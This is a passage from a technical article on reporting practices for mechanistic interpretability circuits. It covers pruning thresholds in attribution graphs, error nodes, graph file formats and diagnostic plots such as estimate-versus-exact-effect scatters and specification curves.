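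Lan and colleagues favour community guidelines that set only minimum requirements and change as researchers learn more. They cite precedents from medicine, software engineering and biology, including MIAME, a 2001 standard for what biologists must publish with gene-expression experiments. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. That is a real risk here, because a report can include every entry in the tables above and still describe a circuit that is unstable and badly estimated. However, the completed tables will let readers see those problems.

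Researchers also now have more reason to check each other's work. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* (2026) describes a reproducibility challenge that has become an official conference track, where replications can appear.

### The cost, and a minimum record

Recording the settings takes almost no computation; the larger burden is on people's time. Human evaluators in Bai and colleagues' study averaged 2.2 hours per project, and spent 3.35 hours or more on many of the human-written ones. MechEvalAgent usually needed less than 30 minutes for AI-generated projects and about an hour for the others.

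Resampling can take hours if each resample requires a complete rerun, but resampling saved scores would avoid nearly all of that time. Seth and colleagues' EAP-IG run on GPT-2, including two faithfulness tests, took 87 seconds, so 100 complete reruns would take about 2.4 hours. When they ran EAP-IG on six models, the slowest run, on the 2.8-billion-parameter Phi-2, took 366 seconds, so 100 reruns would take about ten hours.

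Most of the compute goes to exact patching. Patching all of GPT-2's edges on 256 prompts would take 8.3 million forward passes, but patching a random sample of 64 edges would take only 16,384. A researcher without the compute for a full comparison can therefore still report a small one. Recording "no edge verified" is also much more useful than leaving the entry out.

Exploratory work does not need the full record. A notebook or short post that proposes a few components for further study could include the following:

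1. The code version, the complete settings and the prompt pairs, as files.
2. One sentence with the component type, patch direction, linearisation point and metric, and the scoring formula.
3. The selection rule, the size of the circuit and any other thresholds tried.
4. Exact effects for every component that the text names, plus 20 random ones if the computation allows.
5. The overlap between circuits from resampled scores, or a statement that the result comes from one sample.

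The author should call the result a list of candidates. The remaining fields become necessary if someone later wants to publish the list as a circuit, use it to edit the model, or cite it as evidence of safety. They can fill in most of those fields from the saved files without starting again.

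## Circuit diagrams and error plots

Researchers usually publish a circuit as a diagram, with nodes for components and arrows for the connections, or edges, between them. A readable diagram has room for a few dozen edges, while GPT-2 small has 32,491. Readers therefore see only a small selection of the results and can easily misinterpret it.

### Common misreadings

An effect can exist even if the diagram has no arrow for it. The edge may have scored just below the threshold, the estimate may have been too small, or the method may be unable to represent the effect. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention weights fixed in their attribution graphs, so no arrow can show an influence on where a head attends. In one example, a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it acts mainly through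 attention.

An arrow in a circuit diagram may represent a connection that no one has tested. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) present *circuit-tracer*, a software library for making attribution graphs. One of their diagrams shows how Gemma-2-2B completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". To check the diagram, they suppressed a group of "Texas" features and amplified features for California, and the model's top answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses a representation of the state, but the intervention did not test the arrows leading into the "Texas" group.

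When attention is frozen, changing a feature nearly always changes the features it points to directly, because the experiment repeats the linear calculation behind the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues therefore look at later effects. If the graph shows A → B → C, the informative result of suppressing A is the effect on C.

Adding the numbers along a path does not give its total effect either. In a diagram from edge attribution patching, each score estimates an edge's effect on M. If A influences the output only through B, and nothing else changes B, the arrows A → B and B → output might both score 0.5. Both scores estimate the same effect, so the total is 0.5, not 1. In an attribution graph, a weight is a contribution to the next feature's input. Suppose A supplies 1 of B's 2 units of input, and B supplies 3 units to C. Removing A halves B, so C loses 1.5 units of input as long as B stays active,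 whereas adding the weights would give 4.

### Pruning in attribution graphs

An attribution graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues prune it as follows:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge weight, then rescale the weights so that each node's inputs sum to 1.
2. Multiply the rescaled weights along each path from a node to the output, and add up the paths. The result is the node's influence.
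3. Keep the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence.
4. Recalculate on the smaller graph. Score each edge by its rescaled weight times the influence of the node it enters, and keep the top edges that make up 98% of the total.

They chose both thresholds by hand to keep the graphs readable, and they describe them as arbitrary. The 80% is not the share of the computation that the graph explains. A separate completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from pruned nodes or reconstruction errors. The table shows their results for one prompt.

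| Node threshold | Completeness | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 236 |
| 0.90 | 0.83 | 137 |
| 0.80 (default) | 0.70 | 55 |
| 0.70 | 0.58 | 27 |

A given threshold can produce graphs of different sizes. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the same 80% and 98% thresholds to an image generator, and the pruned graphs had a median of 310 nodes for image targets and 493 for text targets. The text graphs were larger because influence was more evenly spread in the text part of the model.

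Taking absolute values can also hide nodes that matter. If a feature has inputs of 5, −4.9 and 0.1, its total input is 0.2. The third input supplies half of that total but gets only 1% of the influence, so it will probably be missing from the diagram.

Captions often leave these settings out. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues use a node threshold of 0.8 in their example code. The links to the interactive versions of two of their diagrams specify 0.6 and 0.7 instead, but the captions give no threshold.

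### Grouping by hand

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers simplify it further by selecting some nodes and merging similar ones into "supernodes". Ameisen and colleagues group features that respond to similar text, have similar effects on the output or share connections, depending on the claim they want to illustrate. They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. A tidy diagram is not independent evidence for a claim, because the grouping depends on that claim.

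The link to the Dallas diagram lists 26 selected nodes, 19 of them in five named groups. The "Texas" group contains six features at the token "Dallas". One of these features is also active at the final token, where it is a separate node. That node is not in the group, but another researcher could reasonably have included it.

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the arrow between two groups by combining the weights between their members, so positive and negative weights can cancel. They try to avoid this by grouping features whose effects have the same sign. They choose not to measure whether the simplified diagrams are sufficient to explain the output, because the diagrams often omit "boring" but necessary features, such as one that recognises a maths problem. The completeness score of the pruned graph therefore does not apply to the simplified diagram.

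Automation could make grouping faster. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* (2026) uses a language model to sort features into groups by their descriptions. For 97 of 100 prompts about state capitals, the model found a group for the intermediate step. The method ignores layers, token positions and connections, so it could merge two features that have similar descriptions but opposite effects.

### Error nodes

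The interface draws the error terms described earlier as diamonds, called error nodes. These nodes have no incoming arrows, so a reader cannot trace their causes.

In the "DAG" graph of Ameisen and colleagues, the third-largest input to one "say DA_" feature is an error node. Its weight is 0.071, and the two larger inputs have weights of 0.098 and 0.083, but the simplified diagram leaves it out. In the graph for a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not show what led to the model's refusal. A review by researchers from several labs, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, reports that error nodes often prevent researchers from tracing important circuits. A simplified diagram should include at least one combined error node and give its share of the input.

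### What the graph files contain

The website Neuronpedia hosts attribution graphs and specifies a file format for them in *Upload Graph & Feature Details Instructions and Validators*.

| Part of the file | Required | Optional |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Graph name, model, prompt, tokens | Thresholds, generation settings, software version, transcoder source |
| Nodes | Identifier, feature number, layer, token position, type, label | Influence, activation |
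| Links | Source, target, weight | None specified |
| Saved view | None | Selected nodes, supernodes |

A file can therefore be valid without its pruning thresholds. The format also has no field for an exact effect or for whether anyone tested a link, but it does not forbid extra fields, so researchers can add both.

Readers need the raw graph to check the pruning, because with only the display file they can prune the graph further but cannot restore what the researcher removed. A release should therefore include both files. The *circuit-tracer* library can save the raw graph separately, according to its PyPI page, though even the raw graph has at most 7,500 features by default.

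For an edge attribution patching diagram, two tables are enough, and a script should redraw the figure from them. The edge table should list all edges, including those below the threshold, which is practical even for GPT-2. For each edge, it should give the source, target, token positions, signed estimate, exact effect (if measured) and whether the edge appears in the diagram. The node table should give each node's type, label and group.

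### What the diagram should show

| Item | How to show it |
|---|---|
| Nodes | Define them in the caption, and use a different shape for each type |
| Arrows | State whether a weight is an effect on M or a contribution to the next node's input |
| Prompt and token positions | Give the prompt and put each token in its own column, or state that the layout ignores position |
| Sign and size | Use colour for sign and width for size, with a scale |
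| Threshold | Give the rule, the value, and the number of nodes and edges before and after |
| Share left out | Compare the edges that enter the output, so that no path counts twice |
| Evidence | Use solid arrows for exact patches and dashed ones for estimates, and give the number of each |

Newer graphs on Neuronpedia already use shapes this way. In *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, triangles represent attention features and circles represent transcoder features.

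An arrow should be solid only if the researcher patched that edge. If the test covered a whole group, as in the Dallas example, the caption should describe that test. Researchers should also report the prompt carefully. The Dallas diagram's caption gives one wording, but the title of the test results chart gives another, "The state containing Dallas has its capital in".

### How a threshold can change the story

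Suppose a researcher uses edge attribution patching to study the Dallas prompt. The scores in this example are invented. Head A connects "Dallas" directly with "Austin". MLP B identifies the state as Texas, and head C uses this to produce the answer.

| Edge | Estimate | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → head A | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Head A → output | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Dallas → MLP B | 0.34 | 0.62 |
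| MLP B → head C | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Head C → output | 0.33 | 0.61 |

With a minimum score of 0.25, the diagram shows both routes, so a reader would conclude that the model partly works out the state first. With a minimum of 0.30, the edge from B to C disappears, and pruning then removes the rest of that route. Only head A remains, so the model appears to have memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

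The second diagram leaves out 27% of the effect entering the output according to the estimates (0.33 of 1.23), but 47% according to the exact effects (0.61 of 1.31). The two routes are almost equally important, and the linear estimate understated one of them. Dashed arrows and a list of the edges just below the threshold would warn readers that the simpler diagram depends on an unverified score of 0.29. Patching that one edge exactly would then be enough to restore the route.

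### Estimates against exact effects

The first plot to put beside a diagram is the scatter plot of estimates against exact effects described earlier. Both axes should have the same scale, and the plot should include the line where the estimate equals the exact effect. A fitted line can't replace this line, because it can hide estimates that are consistently too large or too small.

The axis labels should state whether the values are signed. Syed and colleagues, for example, define the exact effect with absolute-value bars and the estimate without them. If both axes show absolute values, readers can't see sign errors.

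A few large points can dominate the correlation. Suppose the estimates and exact effects for 99 components are unrelated and vary by about 0.01 around zero, while for one more component both equal 1. The correlation across all 100 is about 0.99, although the estimates contain no information about the exact effects of the other 99. The researcher should also report the correlation without the largest points and add a plot zoomed in around zero.

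Components from a random sample should have their own colour, because a plot of only the largest estimates cannot show false negatives.

Ameisen and colleagues publish similar plots for attribution graphs, comparing one feature's influence on another with the effect of removing the first feature. The average rank correlation over 20 prompts was 0.72, which supports using influence to rank connections. But because influence is a share and its calculation ignores signs, the plots cannot show whether an arrow has the right size or direction.

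### M along the patch

The second plot shows the curve of M along the patch, described earlier, for the components with the largest errors. It should mark every measured point with a dot and include the tangent at the start, so that readers can see the error as the gap between the tangent and the curve at the end of the patch.

A smooth line through a few points can hide a sudden jump between them. Rescaling every curve to run from 0 to 1 makes a small effect look as important as a large one, so the axis should keep the units of M. Components chosen for their large errors are unusual, so a few randomly chosen curves would show what is typical.

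Averaging over prompts is especially misleading. Suppose M is flat on each of ten prompts except for one jump of size 1, which comes a tenth of the way through the patch on the first prompt, two tenths on the second, and so on. The linear estimate is zero on every prompt, but the average rises in ten equal steps and looks almost straight, so a reader would expect the estimate to work well. The plot should show individual prompts as thin lines behind the average.

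### The specification curve

The third plot shows how the conclusion depends on the analysis choices. Mahale adapted it from psychology to study IOI circuits. Each combination of settings has one position on the horizontal axis. The upper panel shows the claim each combination produces, with the most common claims first, so the width of each step is that claim's share of the combinations. The lower panel has a row for each option, with a mark wherever a combination uses it. An option is associated with a claim if its marks cluster under that claim, and has no obvious link to it if the marks are spread evenly.

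Exclusions can change the shape of the whole curve. Mahale's curve omits the combinations that produced no circuit. A step for them would take up 52% of the width and reduce the share of the most common claim from 41% to 20%. Because the exclusions were uneven across metrics, they also created a solid band in the lower panel for comprehensiveness, which lost the fewest combinations.

The widths also depend on which options the researcher included, so adding several near-copies of one method widens the step for the claim that method produces. Mahale avoided one source of duplicates by not varying the corrupted prompts for ablation methods that never use them. The widths are not probabilities that a claim is true, and Mahale calculated no p-values across the combinations because they are not an independent sample.

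Circuits of very different sizes should have separate curves. A researcher can also draw the curve twice, once from estimates and once from exact patches, keeping the settings and their order the same. Comparing the two versions shows which changes in the claim come from the linear approximation.
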